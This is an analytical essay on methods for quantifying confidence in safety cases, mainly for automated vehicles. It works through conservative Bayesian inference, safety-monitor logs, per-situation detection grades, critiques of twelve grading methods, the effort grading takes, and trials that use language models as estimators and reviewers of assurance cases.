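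Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider a vehicle that has driven through the winter and continues into the summer. Difficult scenarios make up 14 per cent of winter driving and 9 per cent of summer driving, so they are 90 per cent confident that summer is no worse. They want to claim that the vehicle fails in at most one scenario in 1,000, and for each season they are 80 per cent confident that it fails in at most one in 10,000. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, their confidence in the claim is 84.4 per cent without winter evidence and 89.9 per cent with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. They estimate that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones.

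These figures seem too high for guaranteed minimums, because a prior can satisfy all the stated conditions and still give lower results. One such prior gives a probability of 0.7 to the vehicle meeting the goal in both seasons, and 0.1 each to meeting it only in winter, only in summer and in neither. With suitable failure rates in each case, confidence is only 0.83 without the winter evidence and at most 0.86 with it. The winter evidence still helps, but the exchange rate of 1,000 to 120 is doubtful.

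The belief that the new conditions are no worse also needs support. Fewer difficult scenarios do not make summer safer if the remaining ones are harder, for example because children play near the crossings until late in the evening. For a software update, the developer would have to show that the new release can still do everything the old one could. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software changes to future work.

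### When the log omits what went wrong

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, August 2026) showed that an assessor who applies the method to records with missing detail may get a result that is far too optimistic, so the word "conservative" can mislead.

One example is a safety monitor that checks each plan of the driving software and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. A detailed log records which failure occurred, while a coarse log records only that the monitor failed. Detailed logs take work, particularly after an intervention. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the developer has to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise to tell whether the braking was necessary.

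As long as there are no failures, a detailed log that separates false alarms from missed dangers gives the same confidence as a coarse log that only counts failures. After one failure, the results can differ greatly. Suppose the assessor's prior concerns only the monitor's total failure rate. A good monitor might then raise occasional false alarms but never miss a danger, and the most sceptical prior assigns all the probability of a good monitor to this kind. If the detailed log records a missed danger, this kind of monitor is ruled out, so confidence drops to zero and no amount of good driving restores it. If the coarse log records only "one failure", the failure could have been a false alarm, so confidence can recover and the assessor with less information ends up more confident.

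A stronger prior reduces the gap but doesn't close it. Salako and Muhammad also consider an assessor who can justify a minimum rate for each kind of failure, here one in 10^15. If the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions, an assessor using the detailed log needs about ten trillion further correct decisions to restore 95 per cent confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as with the coarse log. A fleet of 1,000 cars whose monitors each make ten decisions a second would need more than 30 years of continuous driving with the detailed log, compared with about 12 days with the coarse log.

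These are worst cases, and hardly anyone would believe that a good monitor never misses a danger. But conservative inference is appealing because it guarantees that no prior consistent with the assessor's statement could give a lower result, and that guarantee covers only the evidence the assessor actually used.

For coarse logs, Salako and Muhammad propose that the assessor calculate the confidence for every possible combination of failure types and use the lowest. For two failures, the combinations are two false alarms, two missed dangers, or one of each. The lowest value is safe to use because the confidence from the coarse log is an average of the confidences for these combinations, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. However, the lowest value may be zero, in which case the developer has to improve the log or find evidence for a stronger prior.

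If the assessor has some doubt that successive decisions are independent, the guaranteed confidence rises at first as failure-free decisions accumulate, but eventually falls towards zero. We would also expect a very long run without failures from a mediocre monitor that has stayed in easy conditions. More driving in the same conditions can't rule out that explanation, so the developer has to send the vehicle into different ones.

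### Grades for each driving situation

To find out whether a good record comes from easy conditions, the developer has to keep separate records for different conditions. In *CUBICS*, published the same month, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) describe a method for doing this. It divides the operational design domain into situations, such as "rain, strong wind, night", and keeps a separate subjective opinion about a perception component in each one. It then combines these with opinions about how often each situation occurs to produce an overall grade.

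When the vehicle cannot identify its situation with certainty, CUBICS splits each observation among the possible situations. If the vehicle estimates an 80 per cent probability that it is raining and the detector misses a pedestrian, the method adds 0.8 of a failure to the record for rain and 0.2 to the record for dry weather.

In a synthetic test with eight situations and 5,000 rounds of simulated operation, the estimates approached the failure rates that the researchers had set, and stayed more uncertain for rare situations. The researchers then used BDD100K, a public collection of 100,000 annotated driving images. They trained a network called YOLOv12 to find people, vehicles and traffic signs, and analysed its results on the 10,000 images reserved for validation. For people, the results include:

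| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The first row alone does not show that the network missed 17 of 22 people in fog. The overall grade that CUBICS builds from the separate situations has the same expected rate, 0.653, but 21 times the uncertainty, because it includes the doubt about rare situations and about how common they are. For bicycles, cars and trucks, the uncertainty was 15 to 25 times as large.

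The foggy result is stronger evidence than Herd and colleagues suggest when they treat it mainly as a reason to collect more data. If the 22 observations were independent, the detection rate in fog would very probably lie between about 0.10 and 0.44, well below the rate in clear weather. But several of the people observed may have been in the same picture, which would make the evidence weaker than 22 independent observations. Every miss also counts equally in these rates, whether the person was a distant figure behind a parked car or directly in front of the vehicle.

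The choice of prior matters little where data are plentiful. Moving the base rate from 0.1 to 0.9 changes the expected rate by less than 0.001 in clear daylight but raises it from 0.22 to 0.28 in fog. Wrong labels are more dangerous. The researchers moved up to half of the clear-weather evidence into other situations to imitate a vehicle that misjudges the weather. They concluded that such errors mainly blur the differences between situations and do not create false precision. Their formulas imply a worse outcome for rare situations. If the vehicle labelled just 1 per cent of the clear daytime observations as foggy, the expected rate in fog would double from 0.25 to 0.51 and the uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030, so the grade would become more confident despite being wrong.

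The number of situations is another limit. If ten features with five settings each describe a street scene, there are almost ten million possible situations, most of which would have no observations. A developer therefore has to choose a few conditions that are likely to matter, and the effect of any condition left out, such as dark clothing at night, is hidden in a broader average. For crossings, separating Saturday nights from weekday mornings would make sense, but a developer would do so only if they already suspected a difference.

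CUBICS also gives old observations as much weight as new ones. Suppose a detector finds 9,500 of the first 10,000 pedestrians in some situation, then its lens gets dirty and it finds only 800 of the next 1,000. The combined record still shows a rate of 94 per cent, although the current rate is 80 per cent. Counting each old observation as a tenth of a new one would lower the estimate to about 88 per cent. But the same discount would reduce the 22 people in the fog to the equivalent of two. A developer who wants to notice a dirty lens quickly without losing what little is known about fog therefore needs different discounts for common and rare situations.

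## Are the grades reliable, and are they worth the work?

Road data can correct an inaccurate grade, but only slowly, and hardly at all for rare conditions such as fog. Most grades in a safety case therefore depend on the judgement of the people who assigned them and on the rule used to combine them. A developer who relies on the grades needs to know whether another assessor would have given similar ones, and whether claims with high grades turn out to be true more often than claims with low grades. Researchers have learned more about how the combining rules fail and how much work they take than about either question.

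### An examination of twelve methods

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016; shorter version in *Safety Science*, 2017) examined twelve published methods for calculating confidence. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or a related theory, and one took weighted averages. The two NASA researchers tried to reproduce each method's worked example before changing it, and they kept the original weights and formulas where they could, to make it harder to accuse them of misusing a method.

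Graydon and Holloway found implausible results for nine of the twelve. The other three did not necessarily pass, because two of the papers had no worked example that they could reproduce, and the example for Hobbs and Lloyd's Bayesian network was not suited to changes of this kind.

### One worthless proof among 21 hazards

Graydon and Holloway's clearest counterexample concerns a method by Ayoub and three colleagues, which grades each claim by belief, disbelief and uncertainty. When an argument deals with several hazards separately, the parent claim's grade is the weighted average of the grades below it. The original example had two equally weighted hazards, and Graydon and Holloway extended it to 21.

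A mathematical proof supports the claim that engineers eliminated each of the first 20 hazards, and each proof earns a belief of 0.8. Fault analysis and tests support the claim that the last hazard is rare enough, with a combined belief of 0.815. Belief in the claim that engineers have dealt with all the hazards is then

(20 × 0.800 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.801

Now suppose that somebody entered the wrong premises into the software that checked the proof for hazard 20, so the proof shows nothing about the system. The assessor lowers belief in that claim to 0.05, and the result becomes

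(19 × 0.800 + 0.050 + 0.815) / 21 = 0.765

In another variant, all the proofs are good, but operating records show that hazard 21 occurs far more often than the limit allows. Dempster's rule lowers belief in the claim about hazard 21 from 0.815 to 0.326, which reduces belief in the top claim to 0.777.

| Version of the argument | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the evidence is good | 0.801 | 0.101 | 0.099 |
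| The proof for hazard 20 is worthless | 0.765 | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| Operating records contradict the claim about hazard 21 | 0.777 | 0.127 | 0.096 |

Ayoub and colleagues rejected one version of their argument because its uncertainty was very high compared with its belief. All three versions in the table pass that test, although one has no evidence about a hazard and another includes evidence that a hazard is uncontrolled. Each of the 21 claims has equal weight, so even a belief of zero in hazard 20's claim would lower the total by only 0.038. If hazard 20 were that an automated vehicle fails to see pedestrians at night, a manager who looked only at the 0.765 would have no reason to ask about it.

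Graydon and Holloway also merged the first 19 hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence. They report that belief fell from 0.765 to 0.079, which would make the argument unacceptable. But they divided by 21 when only three claims were left. The correct average is (0.800 + 0.050 + 0.815) / 3, or 0.555, and with an uncertainty of 0.075 the argument would still pass. Their criticism still holds, though the effect is smaller than they reported, because the way an engineer groups hazards shouldn't change belief from 0.765 to 0.555.

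### Failures of other methods

The attribute method of Nair and colleagues can rate the trustworthiness of a hazard log as very high even when the engineers responsible for it are incompetent. The assessor answers questions about the log, including whether somebody independent checked it and whether there is information on the staff's competence. Graydon and Holloway imagined two safety engineers with a long record of incompetence. They work independently, a manager has documented this, and their attendance at hazard workshops is on file. The assessor can truthfully answer every question with "absolutely", since a record of incompetence is also information on competence.

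A method from a project called SERENE estimates how often failures occur and how severe they are as two separate quantities, and derives safety from both. Graydon and Holloway compared two systems with four kinds of failure each:

| Frequency of the failure | Severity in the good system | Severity in the bad system |
|---|---|---|
| 10^−9 | 10^9 | 10 |
| 10^−9 | 10^5 | 10^3 |
| 10^−7 | 10^3 | 10^5 |
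| 10^−3 | 10 | 10^9 |

Multiplying each frequency by its severity and adding the results gives a risk of about 1 for the good system and a million for the bad one. But the method gives them identical grades, because both systems have the same lists of frequencies and severities and the method doesn't track which failures are the severe ones. A developer could make the same mistake by grading "collisions are rare" and "most collisions are minor" separately for a vehicle whose few severe collisions all involve pedestrians.

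Several methods also had no rule for turning a confidence figure into a decision. If a calculation gives 80 per cent, the reader may not know whether that is enough to put the system into service. None of the papers offered good evidence that experts can supply trustworthy figures for how strongly a type of evidence supports a type of claim. Graydon and Holloway concluded that there was no plausible justification for relying on any of these methods when deciding which critical systems to deploy. They did not reject the underlying theories of probability, and they left open the possibility that some of the methods have value.

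### The evidence in favour of the methods

A counterexample does not show that a method usually goes wrong. A method with some absurd results could still be better than unaided judgement, but its proposers would have to show this with experiments or historical records. Most proposers had offered only a worked example with a plausible answer.

In an experiment, Cyra and Górski asked 31 master's students to judge steps in arguments on a verbal scale, and to judge some of the steps twice. A student's two ratings of the same step typically differed by between 0.62 and 1.03 points, depending on the kind of argument. (These figures are root mean squares, which give large differences extra weight.) The method's result differed from a student's rating by between 0.66 and 1.10 points, so it matched the students' ratings almost as closely as their own repeat ratings did.

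Graydon and Holloway found this encouraging but limited. Cyra and Górski had used the experiment to both tune and test the method, apparently without holding back any data for the test. Experienced assessors may also judge differently from students. Most importantly, the experiment tested whether the method reproduces people's judgments, which may have been wrong. The experiment does give some idea of how noisy a single grade can be, since one point on such a scale separates "high" confidence from "very high".

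Nair and colleagues also surveyed 21 safety experts, 13 of whom expected their method to give more accurate assessments. As in the evaluation with nine practitioners, the experts had seen only a presentation and had no data on accuracy.

Newer proposals mostly follow this pattern. Herd and colleagues, for instance, supported their 2026 scheme for Subjective Logic with one simple example.

### Replies to the counterexamples

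Nešić and colleagues argued that earlier methods had never defined what it means for a claim to be true or for a conclusion to follow, so the experts who supplied numbers might have meant different things by them. Their own method, which is very sensitive to a missing premise, passed the four counterexamples they tried, but they knew these when they designed it. Graydon and Holloway had also specified only the direction in which belief should move, not the right value.

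Bloomfield and Rushby rely on the logical review that comes before any calculation in Assurance 2.0. That review would catch the worthless proof only if a reviewer noticed its wrong premises. Otherwise, the assessor would also grade the proof 0.8, and no formula could reveal the mistake.

Another objection is that the average grade depends on how engineers group hazards. Suppose an argument has two sub-claims with grades of 0.95 and 0.50, which average 0.725. If the developer splits the first into ten sub-claims and gives each of them 0.95, the average rises to 0.909. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived, because evidence from a tenth of a test campaign deserves less confidence than evidence from the whole campaign. They are right, but with equal weights each part's grade would have to drop to about 0.75 to keep the average at 0.725, and there is no reason why it should drop by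 exactly that amount. Weighting each sub-claim by its share of the risk answers the objection better. If the original sub-claim covered half of the risk, each of its ten parts covers a twentieth, and the average stays at 0.725 however finely the developer divides it.

### Grades for comparison

Grades can also be defended without claiming that the top grade is an accurate probability. Bloomfield and Rushby would use them to compare arguments, to see how effort is distributed across a case, and to decide how much evidence a less critical component needs. ISO 26262, for example, sorts safety requirements into four levels, and a developer might accept weaker evidence at the lowest. SRI's *Confidence Measures*, a set of slides about the Assurance 2.0 software, likewise says that assessors should use probabilistic doubt to keep track of the weak and strong parts of an argument, not to make overall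 decisions.

This defence has some merit, because comparisons between grades can stay correct even when the absolute figures are badly wrong. Suppose the assessor of the invented crossing case is too generous and halves every doubt. The grades are 0.95 for C1 (the vehicle passes the scenarios) and 0.90 each for C2 (the scenarios represent the district) and C3 (faults lead to a safe stop), when they should be 0.90, 0.80 and 0.80. Adding the doubts then gives a confidence of at least 0.75 in the three claims together instead of 0.50, which is a serious error. But C2 and C3 still have the lowest grades, so the developer will work on the right claims.

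Comparisons between two arguments are less secure. The argument with the worthless proof has an average grade of 0.765, so it ranks above a second argument whose 21 claims are all graded 0.75, even though the first has no evidence about one hazard. Multiplying the grades instead gives 0.0006 for the first and 0.0024 for the second, which reverses the order. A company that wants only a ranking therefore still needs a combining rule that fits the argument. It also needs the same assessor for both arguments, or equally strict ones, because otherwise the ranking may reflect who did the grading.

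Graydon and Holloway had considered the reply that assessors need some method and that numbers are at least systematic. They answered that a systematic method can still be consistently wrong, and that readers may trust a number more than a verbal judgement even when the number has no better support. Assessors who only rank the claims by confidence, without giving numbers, would avoid some of that danger.

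### What practitioners use

Engineers who write safety cases seem to share the doubts about numbers. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, by Diemert, Shortt and Weber, reports interviews with 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. Their most common methods were reviews by colleagues, searching for defeaters and comparison with checklists, and they generally preferred qualitative methods. Bloomfield and Rushby, who cite the study, mention scepticism that a nuanced assessment can be "reduced to a number".

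Participants described barriers including the extra work, too little guidance on applying the methods, the subjectivity of the results and doubt about whether the methods can be trusted. Some barriers reinforce one another. For example, a team without guidance on choosing weights will choose them by intuition, and then has good reason to distrust the result.

Interviews with 19 people can show which objections exist, but not how common they are across the industry or whether the preferred methods work better. Peer reviewers don't have to choose weights, but they may still disagree, and a written verdict such as "adequate" makes their disagreement harder to see than two different grades would.

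### How long grading takes

Diemert and Weber's model estimates the extra work by multiplying the number of decisions an assessor has to make by an assumed time for each. The Bayesian network of Hobbs and Lloyd needs one probability for each piece of evidence, while the Dempster-Shafer method of Idmessaoud and colleagues needs two ratings for each piece, and also more parameters for each claim. In the worst case for Certus, the assessor writes a separate line for every combination of the nine levels.

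These are the estimates for an argument with about 350 elements, close to the average of six published cases:

| Method | Decisions, worst case | Decisions, average case | Hours, average case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certus | 10,141 | 390 | 13 |
| Bayesian network | 971 | 480 | 14 |
| Dempster-Shafer | 1,716 | 735 | 26 |

Diemert and Weber acknowledge that the times come from intuition. They assume five minutes for each rating of evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about how claims combine. With 132 pieces of evidence, the ratings alone take 11 hours, which is most of the total for Certus and for the Bayesian network. The Dempster-Shafer method takes almost twice as long, mainly because it needs two ratings for each piece of evidence and they allow five minutes for each. An assessor who has just read a test report could probably give both ratings in the same five minutes, which would reduce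 the estimate from 26 hours to about 15.

The formula for the size of the argument also contains an error. In a tree with h levels of claims and n sub-claims under each, the model counts n^h − 1 claims. This is right only if n is 2. The general formula is

(n^h − 1) / (n − 1)

With the model's values of n = 1.72 and h = 10, the tree has about 313 claims, not 226. The correction adds only about an hour to each estimate, because rating the evidence takes most of the time. The worst cases grow by at least about a third, to roughly 14,000 decisions for Certus, 1,300 for the Bayesian network and 2,300 for Dempster-Shafer.

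For the average case, Diemert and Weber also assume that only one step in five needs individual attention and that software supplies default values for the rest. They took that share from their own earlier work with Certus. For the Bayesian network, this means that about 180 of the 226 claims would get a default value for doubt about the inference. The objection about police officers at crossings is a doubt of this kind, and an assessor who accepted the default would save a little time but might never consider it.

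Diemert and Weber also developed Certus, and Diemert works for a company that sells software for managing assurance cases, so an independent timing study would be useful. Even so, 13 to 26 hours is little compared with the work of writing a case with over a hundred pieces of evidence. The time-consuming part is understanding that evidence, which a careful reviewer has to do whether or not they grade it. Five minutes might be enough to confirm that somebody signed a report, but not to find out whether the recordings behind C2 represent the district's crossings.

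### Probabilities for a frontier AI safety case

Barrett and colleagues used Assurance 2.0 to try to produce confidence numbers for part of a safety case template for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The template is used to argue that a system can't give dangerous help with cyberattacks. The subject is far from driving, but the trial provides evidence about the grading method.

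Credible probabilities proved hard to obtain. Barrett and colleagues worried that outsiders could not check a developer's subjective figures, so they adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see one another's reasoning and then revise. They replaced the experts with language models. This makes the procedure easier to repeat and leaves a written record of the reasons for each figure.

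Repeatability is useful, but a repeatable method can still be inaccurate. Graydon and Holloway point out that a method that always gives "medium" is perfectly repeatable. Language models trained on similar texts may also make the same mistake, in which case their agreement is little evidence that a grade is correct.

The trial also showed how precise the inputs would have to be. For the product to reach 95 per cent, each of the seven components would need 99.3 per cent confidence. If each deserved 98 per cent, the product would be only 87 per cent. The assessor would therefore have to tell 99.3 from 98 per cent, whereas the students in Cyra and Górski's experiment often failed to give the same word twice.

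Barrett and colleagues nevertheless recommended assessing confidence in this way, because the process can improve the safety case even if the final figure is doubtful. They developed a procedure for deciding which defeaters to investigate first, based on how much each would lower confidence, whether it would break the argument's logic, how likely it is to be justified and how much effort it would take to resolve. In the crossing case, the missing Saturday nights would rank near the top, since the doubt is plausible, affects C2 directly and could be resolved with only a few weeks of recordings. Rough figures are enough for that decision. Barrett and colleagues also wanted people from outside the company to challenge the safety case, because developers have blind spots about their own systems.

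### Language models as reviewers

If reviewing takes most of the time, automating it would save more time than simplifying the grades. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, asked four language models to review four assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation. One case was for the part of the automated driving system Baidu Apollo that predicts how other road users will move. Each model reviewed every case against each of four criteria, with three kinds of instructions and five repetitions, for a total of 960 reviews across the four models. The models also rated each case from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed).

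Although the average ratings were all between 2.5 and 3.75, the models' ratings agreed only about as often as chance would predict. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, ranged from −0.16 to 0.15. Part of the reason may be that most ratings were near the middle of the scale, which leaves little variation to agree about. Either way, the ratings would not help a developer tell a good case from a poor one.

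Detailed instructions that set out the steps of a review improved the written comments considerably. One of the researchers rated how informative the reviews were, with 1 as the best score, and the range of average ratings improved from 2.65–3.65 to 1.1–2.05. In the safety case for a drug infusion pump, for example, DeepSeek-R1 flagged the claim that "overinfusion" is mitigated as unsupported and suggested adding test results or a hazard analysis. This comment is correct and useful, though software that checks only the structure of an argument could also find a claim with nothing beneath it.

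All four models made errors. They sometimes referred to parts of a case that did not exist, failed to list all the elements with duplicate labels when asked, or overlooked labels that broke the notation's naming rules. Yu and colleagues concluded that people still have to check and refine the reviews. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so their error rates are a poor guide to what current models can do.

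The study had no expert reviews to compare with, so it did not measure agreement with human reviewers. A single researcher rated all 960 outputs after agreeing on guidelines with a colleague. A developer considering such a tool for automated driving could test it by planting known faults in a safety case, such as a scenario set without night-time recordings, and counting the faults it finds and the false alarms it raises.

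### Agreement between assessors and safety in service

None of these studies measured whether independent assessors give similar grades to the same safety case, or whether systems with better grades have fewer accidents. Cyra and Górski compared each student's assessments with one another and with the results of a formula, Yu and colleagues compared language models with one another, and the surveys collected opinions. Graydon and Holloway had asked for both kinds of evidence in 2016, and for checks that different but equally acceptable arguments for the same system receive similar grades.

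A study of agreement between assessors would take a modest amount of work. If ten assessors graded the same 350-element argument, Diemert and Weber's estimates suggest that the grading would take 130 to 260 hours in total, plus the time to read the evidence. Researchers could then check whether the assessors rank the claims in the same order, which is all that the defence based on comparison requires.

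It is harder to test how well the grades predict outcomes. Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecaster. If a forecaster's predictions of sunshine have been wrong one time in 20, people can reasonably be 95 per cent confident in the next one. No such record exists for safety cases, because accidents are rare and companies usually keep their arguments confidential.

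Companies with fleets on the road could start by checking the grades of lower claims, which prove false more often than the top claim and do less harm when they do. If a developer had graded 200 such claims at 0.90 and another 200 at 0.99, about 20 of the first group and two of the second should eventually prove false. If 40 and 35 proved false instead, the grades would be too high and would barely distinguish strong claims from weak ones. The developer would have to investigate both groups equally thoroughly, since otherwise the second group might have a better record only because nobody had looked for problems there.
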